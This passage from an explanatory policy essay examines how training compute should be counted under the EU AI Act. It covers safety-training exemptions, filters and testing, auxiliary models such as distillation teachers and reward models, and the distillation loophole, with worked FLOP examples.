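The results for gpt-oss-safeguard partly support that warning. OpenAI trained the models to label content, but their general-knowledge scores at the lowest reasoning setting also rose, from 74.1 to 78.1 for the larger model and from 67.0 to 72.2 for the smaller one. At the highest setting, the scores barely changed. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, and the models may now reason for longer at the lowest setting. But if the gain is real, this training would not qualify for the exemption. An auditor would need general tests from before and after the training to check whether it is.

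Refusal training can be even harder to separate from other training. OpenAI teaches its main reasoning models the text of its safety policies and trains them to reason about what is safe. This training could improve both a model's reasoning and its refusals, and there is no obvious way to divide the operations between the two.

Counting real safety work would rarely push a model over the 1e25 FLOP threshold. In the invented example, refusal training takes 2.4e20 FLOP. Even if it took 1% of pre-training compute, as one kind of fine-tuning did for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, the total for a 9.9e24 FLOP model would stay just below 1e25. Separate filters don't add to the main model's figure under the joint-training rule.

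An exemption could have a larger effect if developers used it for mixed training. Suppose a model took 1.05e25 FLOP, a fifth of it for reinforcement learning. The developer could bring the total below 1e25 by classifying a quarter of that reinforcement learning as safety work. The exemption would most benefit developers that stretch the definition of safety, which is a good reason to side with Erben and colleagues. Even without an exemption, their 20% rule would spare developers from tracking such small amounts of safety training in detail, and nobody would have to judge what the training was for.

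Casper and colleagues' concern makes more sense under their project-wide count, which would include a developer's safety tests and the 7.2e23 FLOP used to pre-train its own 8-billion-parameter base model for a filter. The safety exemption would remove both. But if the developer also sold the base model as a small chatbot, it could hardly claim to have trained the model only to reduce risk. A developer that built its filter on someone else's free, open model wouldn't need the safety exemption for the base model, because open resources are already exempt.

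The compute needed to run filters probably deters developers from using them more than any effect on reported training compute does. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute. Anthropic's earlier filters increased its compute use by 23.7%, according to its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, while a newer design adds only about 1%. Running a filter for users isn't training, so none of this compute counts toward a training-compute threshold.

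### Testing the model or the filtered product

Whether a safety test should include a filter depends on what the test measures, even if the filter is left out of the main model's compute. The compute count covers the training that produced a set of weights. A safety test may measure what those weights make possible or what users can get from the finished product.

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names, with different levels of protection (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The main model has the same training-compute figure under both names, but test results can differ between the two versions.

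Anthropic's system card for an earlier pair of models, *Claude Fable 5*, reports that Fable scored about as well as Mythos where its safety classifiers did not trigger, and about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, where they did. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), attributes the match with Opus to a classifier that passed some tasks to Opus. Some of Fable's results were therefore for a system that combined Fable, the classifier and Opus. For the next version, paddo reports a gap of 5.1 points between Fable and Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and says Anthropic attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards.

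A regulator who wants to know how capable the model is should look at Mythos's results. This fits the EU's procedure for contesting a systemic-risk classification, in which safety measures don't count in the provider's favour. Fable's results are more useful for judging what the public can do with the product, including how often the safeguards interfere with harmless work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 reports the overall level of risk, which Anthropic tested on Mythos, and describes Fable's safeguards separately. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The filters don't remove that ability, but they allow Anthropic to offer the model to everyone.

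Suppose a model without a filter gives unsafe replies to 10 of 100 harmful requests. In Meta's tests on English text, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe replies, so about 3 would reach the user with that filter. It also wrongly flagged 11% of safe replies. Evaluators who tested the model alone would find the 10 unsafe replies but none of the mistaken blocks. They could measure what users experience by testing the filtered product, but the result would no longer apply if someone ran the model without the filter.

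Refusal training comes with a model's downloadable weights, but whoever runs the model can leave out a separate classifier or probe. Testing such a model without the filter is therefore essential. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep the filter on for every user, which makes the filtered test more informative. The company still needs the unfiltered result to know how much depends on the filter.

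Filters may also need their own safety tests. OpenAI advises against using gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot, but tested it as one because anyone can download it and use it that way. On the standard tests for disallowed content, the filters generally scored within 1 to 3 points of the original gpt-oss models, though they did worse in some categories of a harder test. OpenAI did not repeat its worst-case tests for biology and cybersecurity but relied on its earlier gpt-oss results, because it had added no new data on those subjects when it trained the filters.

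## Models used only to train another model

An auxiliary model is one that a developer uses to train another model. For example, a developer might train a large model, use it to teach a smaller one, and release only the smaller one. Unlike a safety filter, the large model is used only before the product is released. The product contains none of the large model's weights, but it might be much worse without that model.

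Developers use several kinds:

- A **teacher**, in the technique called distillation, gives a student model its probabilities for every possible next token. Ordinary text shows only which token came next, while the probabilities also show which others would have been reasonable.
- A **reward model** scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning.
- A **data generator** writes texts for another model to train on.
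- An **adversary** trains alongside the main model, and each improves by exposing the other's weaknesses.

### Three separate costs

Epoch AI separates three uses of compute in distillation, and Erben and colleagues make the same division for synthetic data. The developer trains the auxiliary model, runs it to produce something useful, and trains the final model on the result. Suppose the auxiliary model has Nₐ parameters and trained on Dₐ tokens. It then processes T tokens for a final model with N parameters, which trains on D tokens. The costs are:

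- training the auxiliary model: 6NₐDₐ
- running it: 2NₐT
- training the final model: 6ND

Running the auxiliary model may take a lot of compute. If a teacher processes every token that its student trains on, T equals D, and running the teacher takes Nₐ/(3N) times as much compute as training the student. Running the teacher therefore takes more compute than training the student if the teacher is more than three times the student's size.

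The results of distillation can justify the compute used to train the teacher model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model with 40% fewer parameters than its teacher, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and needed about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Counting only the student's training would make such a model appear to have needed remarkably little compute.

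### Preference optimisation and the Tülu case

Erben and colleagues work through these costs for Tülu 405B, an open language model from the research institute Ai2. Ai2's *Tülu 3* (2024) describes the training recipe for the smaller models in the same family. One stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other:

1. Several models answer each prompt. Some come from other developers, and one is Tülu itself after fine-tuning.
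2. OpenAI's GPT-4o rates every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average becomes the preferred one, and the developer picks the rejected one at random from those with lower averages.
3. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model, processes both answers, and the developer records how probable it finds each.
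4. Training makes the preferred answer more probable than it was under the reference model, and the rejected answer less probable.

In its basic form, the loss for one pair is:

loss = −log σ(β × [(log p₁ − log r₁) − (log p₂ − log r₂)])

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the preferred and rejected answers, and r₁ and r₂ are the reference model's. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference in brackets. The two models start out identical, so the difference is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training raises the preferred answer's log-probability from −20 to −19 and lowers the rejected one's from −18 to −19. The difference becomes 1 − (−1) = 2, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.60.

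DPO needs no separate reward model because the preference pairs already contain GPT-4o's judgements. It still creates intermediate products, which Erben and colleagues sort by whether another developer could use them.

| Product | Reusable for another model? | Compute counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, answers, ratings and selected pairs | yes | no |
| Reference model's probabilities | no | yes |
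| Probabilities from the model in training | no | yes |

The reference model's probabilities are the difficult case. Ai2 could calculate them in advance and store them, like a dataset, but they describe only one particular model and would be of no use for training a different one. Counting them adds a forward pass, or 2 operations per parameter per token, to the usual 6. The study estimates that the stage used 150 million tokens:

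8 × (150 × 10⁶) × (405 × 10⁹) ≈ 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The original model took about 4e25 FLOP to train, some 80,000 times as much. A larger token count would hardly change the conclusion. Ai2 made preference data from roughly 200,000 to 300,000 prompts for the smaller models. With 300,000 pairs and 1,000 tokens in each answer, the stage would take 1.9e21 FLOP, still only 0.005% of the compute used to train the original model.

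The study's treatment of the answers is open to question. Tülu itself wrote some of them, so they depended on the state of the model at that point, and the study's second test question seems to include them. Ai2 also found that adding its own model's answers worked better than using only other models' answers, which suggests that part of their value was specific to Tülu. If the 405-billion-parameter model wrote one 500-token answer to each of 300,000 prompts, the answers took about 1.2e20 FLOP. That amount is trivial here, but the same argument applies to methods that generate far more text.

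Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider with a private version of this dataset would count the forward passes used to generate all the answers, including answers it never put into a pair. Ai2 could leave out these forward passes because it published its data.

Erben and colleagues report that average benchmark performance rose from 58.2 after fine-tuning to 61.2 after DPO. These scores don't match those Ai2 published for the 405-billion-parameter model, so they are better evidence of the typical gain than of that model's performance. Even so, a three-point gain is far out of proportion to the roughly 0.001% of compute used to produce it. Erben and colleagues call the overall improvement marginal but warn that such techniques can greatly improve particular abilities, including some that matter for systemic risk. Changing the compute boundary wouldn't reveal these improvements,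 because the total stays at 4e25 whether the developer counts this stage in full or not at all, so a regulator would have to test the model to notice them.

### Reward models and value models

Reinforcement learning can involve several auxiliary models at once. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of its own attempts. A reward model of the same size scores the attempts, and a frozen reference copy keeps the main model from drifting too far from its starting point. A value model, also the same size, learns to predict the reward while an attempt is still unfinished. (Some methods do without one.)

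| Work | Operations per parameter per token | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the attempts | 2 | 2e23 |
| Running the reward model | 2 | 2e23 |
| Running the reference copy | 2 | 2e23 |
| Running and updating the value model | 6 | 6e23 |
| Updating the main model | 6 | 6e23 |
| Total | 18 | 1.8e24 |

A developer that applied 6ND to the main model alone would report 6e23 FLOP, a third of the total.

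Erben and colleagues recommend counting the compute used to run a frozen reward model but not the compute used to train it. The European Commission also lets providers leave out the training of reward models and value functions. Its guidelines don't mention running these models, but the general rule covers that compute because it contributes to the main model's capabilities. In this example, a provider could leave out the 4e23 FLOP of backward passes that update the value model, which would bring the total down to 1.4e24 FLOP.

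Leaving out the reward model's training usually makes little difference to the total. If the developer started the reward model from a copy of the main model's base, training it on a million pairs of 1,000-token answers took 1.2e21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used in the reinforcement learning stage. The base model's pre-training is already in the main model's total.

The exclusion would matter more if a developer pre-trained a large model specifically to check answers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers credited their gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad partly to a "universal verifier" and reward models. Building such models can also require millions of sample answers. The Commission's exclusion has no upper limit, so a provider could leave out a verifier's training compute even if it exceeded that of the model the verifier helped to train.

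### Models that train each other

A generative adversarial network pairs a generator, which produces imitation images, with a discriminator, which detects them. The generator learns from the error signal passed back through the discriminator. The developer normally releases only the generator.

Suppose the generator has 1 billion parameters and the discriminator has 500 million, and both process images in small pieces, as an image encoder does. In each round, the discriminator learns from one real piece and one generated piece, then the generator learns from another generated piece.

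- Training the discriminator takes 12 operations for each of its parameters, plus 2 for each generator parameter to produce the imitation.
- Training the generator takes 6 operations for each of its parameters, plus 4 for each discriminator parameter, since those weights stay frozen in this step.

Over a trillion rounds, this comes to 8e21 FLOP for each network, or 1.6e22 altogether. Applying 6ND to the generator alone gives only 6e21.

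Erben and colleagues would count all 1.6e22, because the generator and discriminator each get a training signal that depends on the other's current state. This dependence is the important difference from a reward model, which a developer can finish training, store and use for several projects. A discriminator is useful only if it improves along with its generator.

The European Commission's annex doesn't mention discriminators. A discriminator scores outputs much as a reward model does, so a provider could call it an auxiliary model and exclude the 6e21 FLOP used to update it. A regulator could reply that those updates contributed to the generator's capabilities. But the Commission lets providers exclude the compute used to train value models, which are also trained alongside the main model, so the provider would have a reasonable case.

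### One student under three rules

Suppose a developer pre-trains a teacher with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6e25 FLOP. It keeps the teacher private and trains a student with 40 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4e24. It could use the teacher in two ways:

- The teacher processes all 10 trillion tokens, and the student learns from its probabilities. Running the teacher takes 8e24 FLOP.
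- The teacher writes 4 trillion tokens of text, and the developer keeps the best trillion and mixes them with 9 trillion tokens of ordinary text. Running the teacher takes 3.2e24 FLOP.

| What counts | Learning from probabilities | Learning from texts |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 2.4e24 | 2.4e24 |
| Commission's guidelines | 1.04e25 | 5.6e24 |
| Parameter-update test | 1.04e25 | 2.4e24 |
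| Project-wide count | 4.64e25 | 4.16e25 |

In the first case, the compute used to run the teacher takes the student just past the EU threshold of 1e25 FLOP. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher in distillation, but not the forward passes the teacher makes for its student. In the second case, the forward passes that generated the texts count because the texts are private. The provider has to include the compute used to generate the 3 trillion tokens it discarded, which is three-quarters of the 3.2e24 FLOP.

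Erben and colleagues count distillation from a teacher's probabilities but exclude reusable synthetic texts. This distinction is hard to justify by their own test. If the teacher processes a fixed set of documents, its probabilities don't depend on the student, so the developer could store them and train another student on them. The result would be different if the student wrote the text and the teacher assessed it, because the teacher's output would then depend on what the student could do at the time. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that distillation still needs special consideration.

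Casper and colleagues would count the teacher's training, but only because the developer paid for it. If the developer had used a free, open teacher to write the texts, they would count only the student's own training and the 3.2e24 FLOP for running the teacher, a total of 5.6e24 FLOP. They would apparently reach the same figure if the developer bought the texts from a company with a closed model, since they count the compute a developer incurs through its purchases. The total would therefore be about seven times as high for a developer that trained a private teacher as for one that bought texts from an equally good teacher.

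How the developer builds the student can matter as much. If the developer removed layers from the teacher and then distilled the teacher into what remained, the student would contain some of the teacher's weights. The Commission's rule on reused weights would then count the teacher's training compute, while the exclusion for distillation would leave it out. The cautious total, which includes that compute, would be above 3.6e25 FLOP, even though the student might perform no better than one trained from random weights.

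A developer can also train the student while the teacher is still in training. Epoch AI notes that Meta used this method, called codistillation, for Llama 4 Maverick, with its larger Behemoth model as the teacher. The teacher already calculates its probabilities for its own training, so supplying them to the student takes almost no extra compute. In the first case above, the developer could argue that the 8e24 FLOP belongs to the teacher's training and that the student's total is only 2.4e24 FLOP. A regulator could answer that the same forward passes contributed to both models. The guidelines have no rule for compute that contributes to two models at once.

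### The distillation loophole

Casper and colleagues call this kind of undercounting the distillation loophole. In the second case above, the developer used 4.16e25 FLOP on the teacher and student together, but both the Commission's count and the parameter-update test give the released model less than 1e25 FLOP. Casper and colleagues credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting teacher models, but the final version excludes the training of those models.

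Their main example is DeepSeek-V3. They write that DeepSeek produced it partly by distilling its more powerful R1 model, and that the widely quoted budget of about $6 million leaves out R1's training. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, gives the DeepSeek figure as $5.576 million and cites it as an example of converting chip-hours into dollars at market rates. The figure is therefore the price of a certain amount of chip time, not the cost of a whole project.

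The effect of leaving out the teacher, R1, depends on whether it shared a base model with the student, V3. If R1 started from V3's base and needed about as much reinforcement learning as the closely related R1-Zero, counting each stage once would add about a fifth to V3's budget, or roughly $1.1 million. If R1 had a separate base of similar size, the total would more than double. A narrow count can therefore leave out a teacher, but the omitted cost need not be many times the reported one.

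Erben and colleagues give two reasons not to count an auxiliary model's training. It is very hard to measure how much that training improved the data the model produced. Even if someone could measure the improvement in the final model, they would have no reliable way to convert it into a share of the auxiliary model's compute.

The developer may also not know how much compute was used to train the models that generated its data. UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, was built with 17 models, many of them closed. Ai2 used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the answers in its new fine-tuning datasets, and it would need private figures from both companies to count the compute used to train those models.

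Neither reason is convincing for a developer's own private teacher model. The developer knows how much compute it used to train the teacher, and compute accounting doesn't usually require measuring each part's contribution. When a provider merges several models, it counts all their training compute even if one contributed very little.

A better reason not to count the teacher in full is that doing so would cover far too many students. Suppose the developer also distilled its 3.6e25 FLOP teacher into a 1-billion-parameter model, using a trillion tokens. Training this student takes 6e21 FLOP, and running the teacher takes 8e23 FLOP. If the teacher's training were included, the student would be presumed to have capabilities matching the most advanced models, even though it is small enough to run on a phone. If the developer made ten such students, the same 3.6e25 FLOP would be counted ten times.

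If a developer places a teacher above the threshold on the market, the AI Act covers that teacher in its own right. The developer then has to assess the teacher's risks, so counting the teacher's training compute again for every student would add little.

This argument fails when the developer never releases the teacher. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the European Commission quotes, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a private teacher. The developer would then have no systemic-risk duties for the teacher, and the student would be below the threshold.

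The guidelines' broad definition of a model might partly close this gap. The Commission had distillation in mind when it wrote that definition, so a student could count as a later version of its teacher. But this is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of the teacher's training from the student's compute, and the guidelines don't explain how the two fit together.

Regulators could avoid both problems by asking providers to report the teacher's training compute separately. In the invented example, the provider would report 5.6e24 FLOP for the student and 3.6e25 FLOP for its private teacher. The student's total would stay comparable with other models' totals, and the Commission would know to look more closely at the student's capabilities. A developer that used an outside model as the teacher could name it and leave the teacher's figure blank.

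### How much compute these methods use

When lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Auxiliary models could then have little effect on a reported total unless the total included the compute used to train them. But in 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. It expected reasoning training to overtake pre-training soon. Growth that fast can't last once reasoning training takes up much of a developer's total compute, so the estimate is better evidence that its share is rising than of how large that share will become.

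Shares of training time can be a misleading guide to shares of compute. *Olmo 3* reports about 47 days of pre-training and 9 days of later training, or 16% of the schedule, for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. But much of those 9 days went on evaluation, cluster problems and trying different settings. For the fine-tuning stage, the developers ran four versions in parallel for 36 hours, each on 256 chips. Together these used 1,536 chip-days, compared with about 40,700 for pre-training. A single version used 384 chip-days, less than 1% of the pre-training figure. The right share for this stage depends on how many of the four versions went into the final weights, and the developers did some merging before they confirmed a checkpoint.

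If reinforcement learning grows to match pre-training, whether a model passes a threshold could depend on how the developer counts auxiliary work. Suppose a model uses 6e24 FLOP for pre-training and another 6e24 for reinforcement learning, with the latter divided as in the earlier table. The total is 1.2e25 FLOP. If the developer counts only the updates to the main model's weights, reinforcement learning adds 2e24 and the total is 8e24.

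Generating synthetic data can also take a substantial share of the compute, although Epoch AI calls phi-4, the example given earlier, a relatively extreme case. Synthetic data now includes practice environments as well as texts. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese language model, used models to create whole environments with tools, tasks and marking criteria.

Developers also use models to filter existing data. If a model with 100 billion parameters processes 15 trillion tokens to select which to keep, that takes 3e24 FLOP, more than it took to train the student in the earlier example. Erben and colleagues exclude data preprocessing. The European Commission doesn't mention filtering, but its general rule appears to include it, because developers filter data to make the model more capable.
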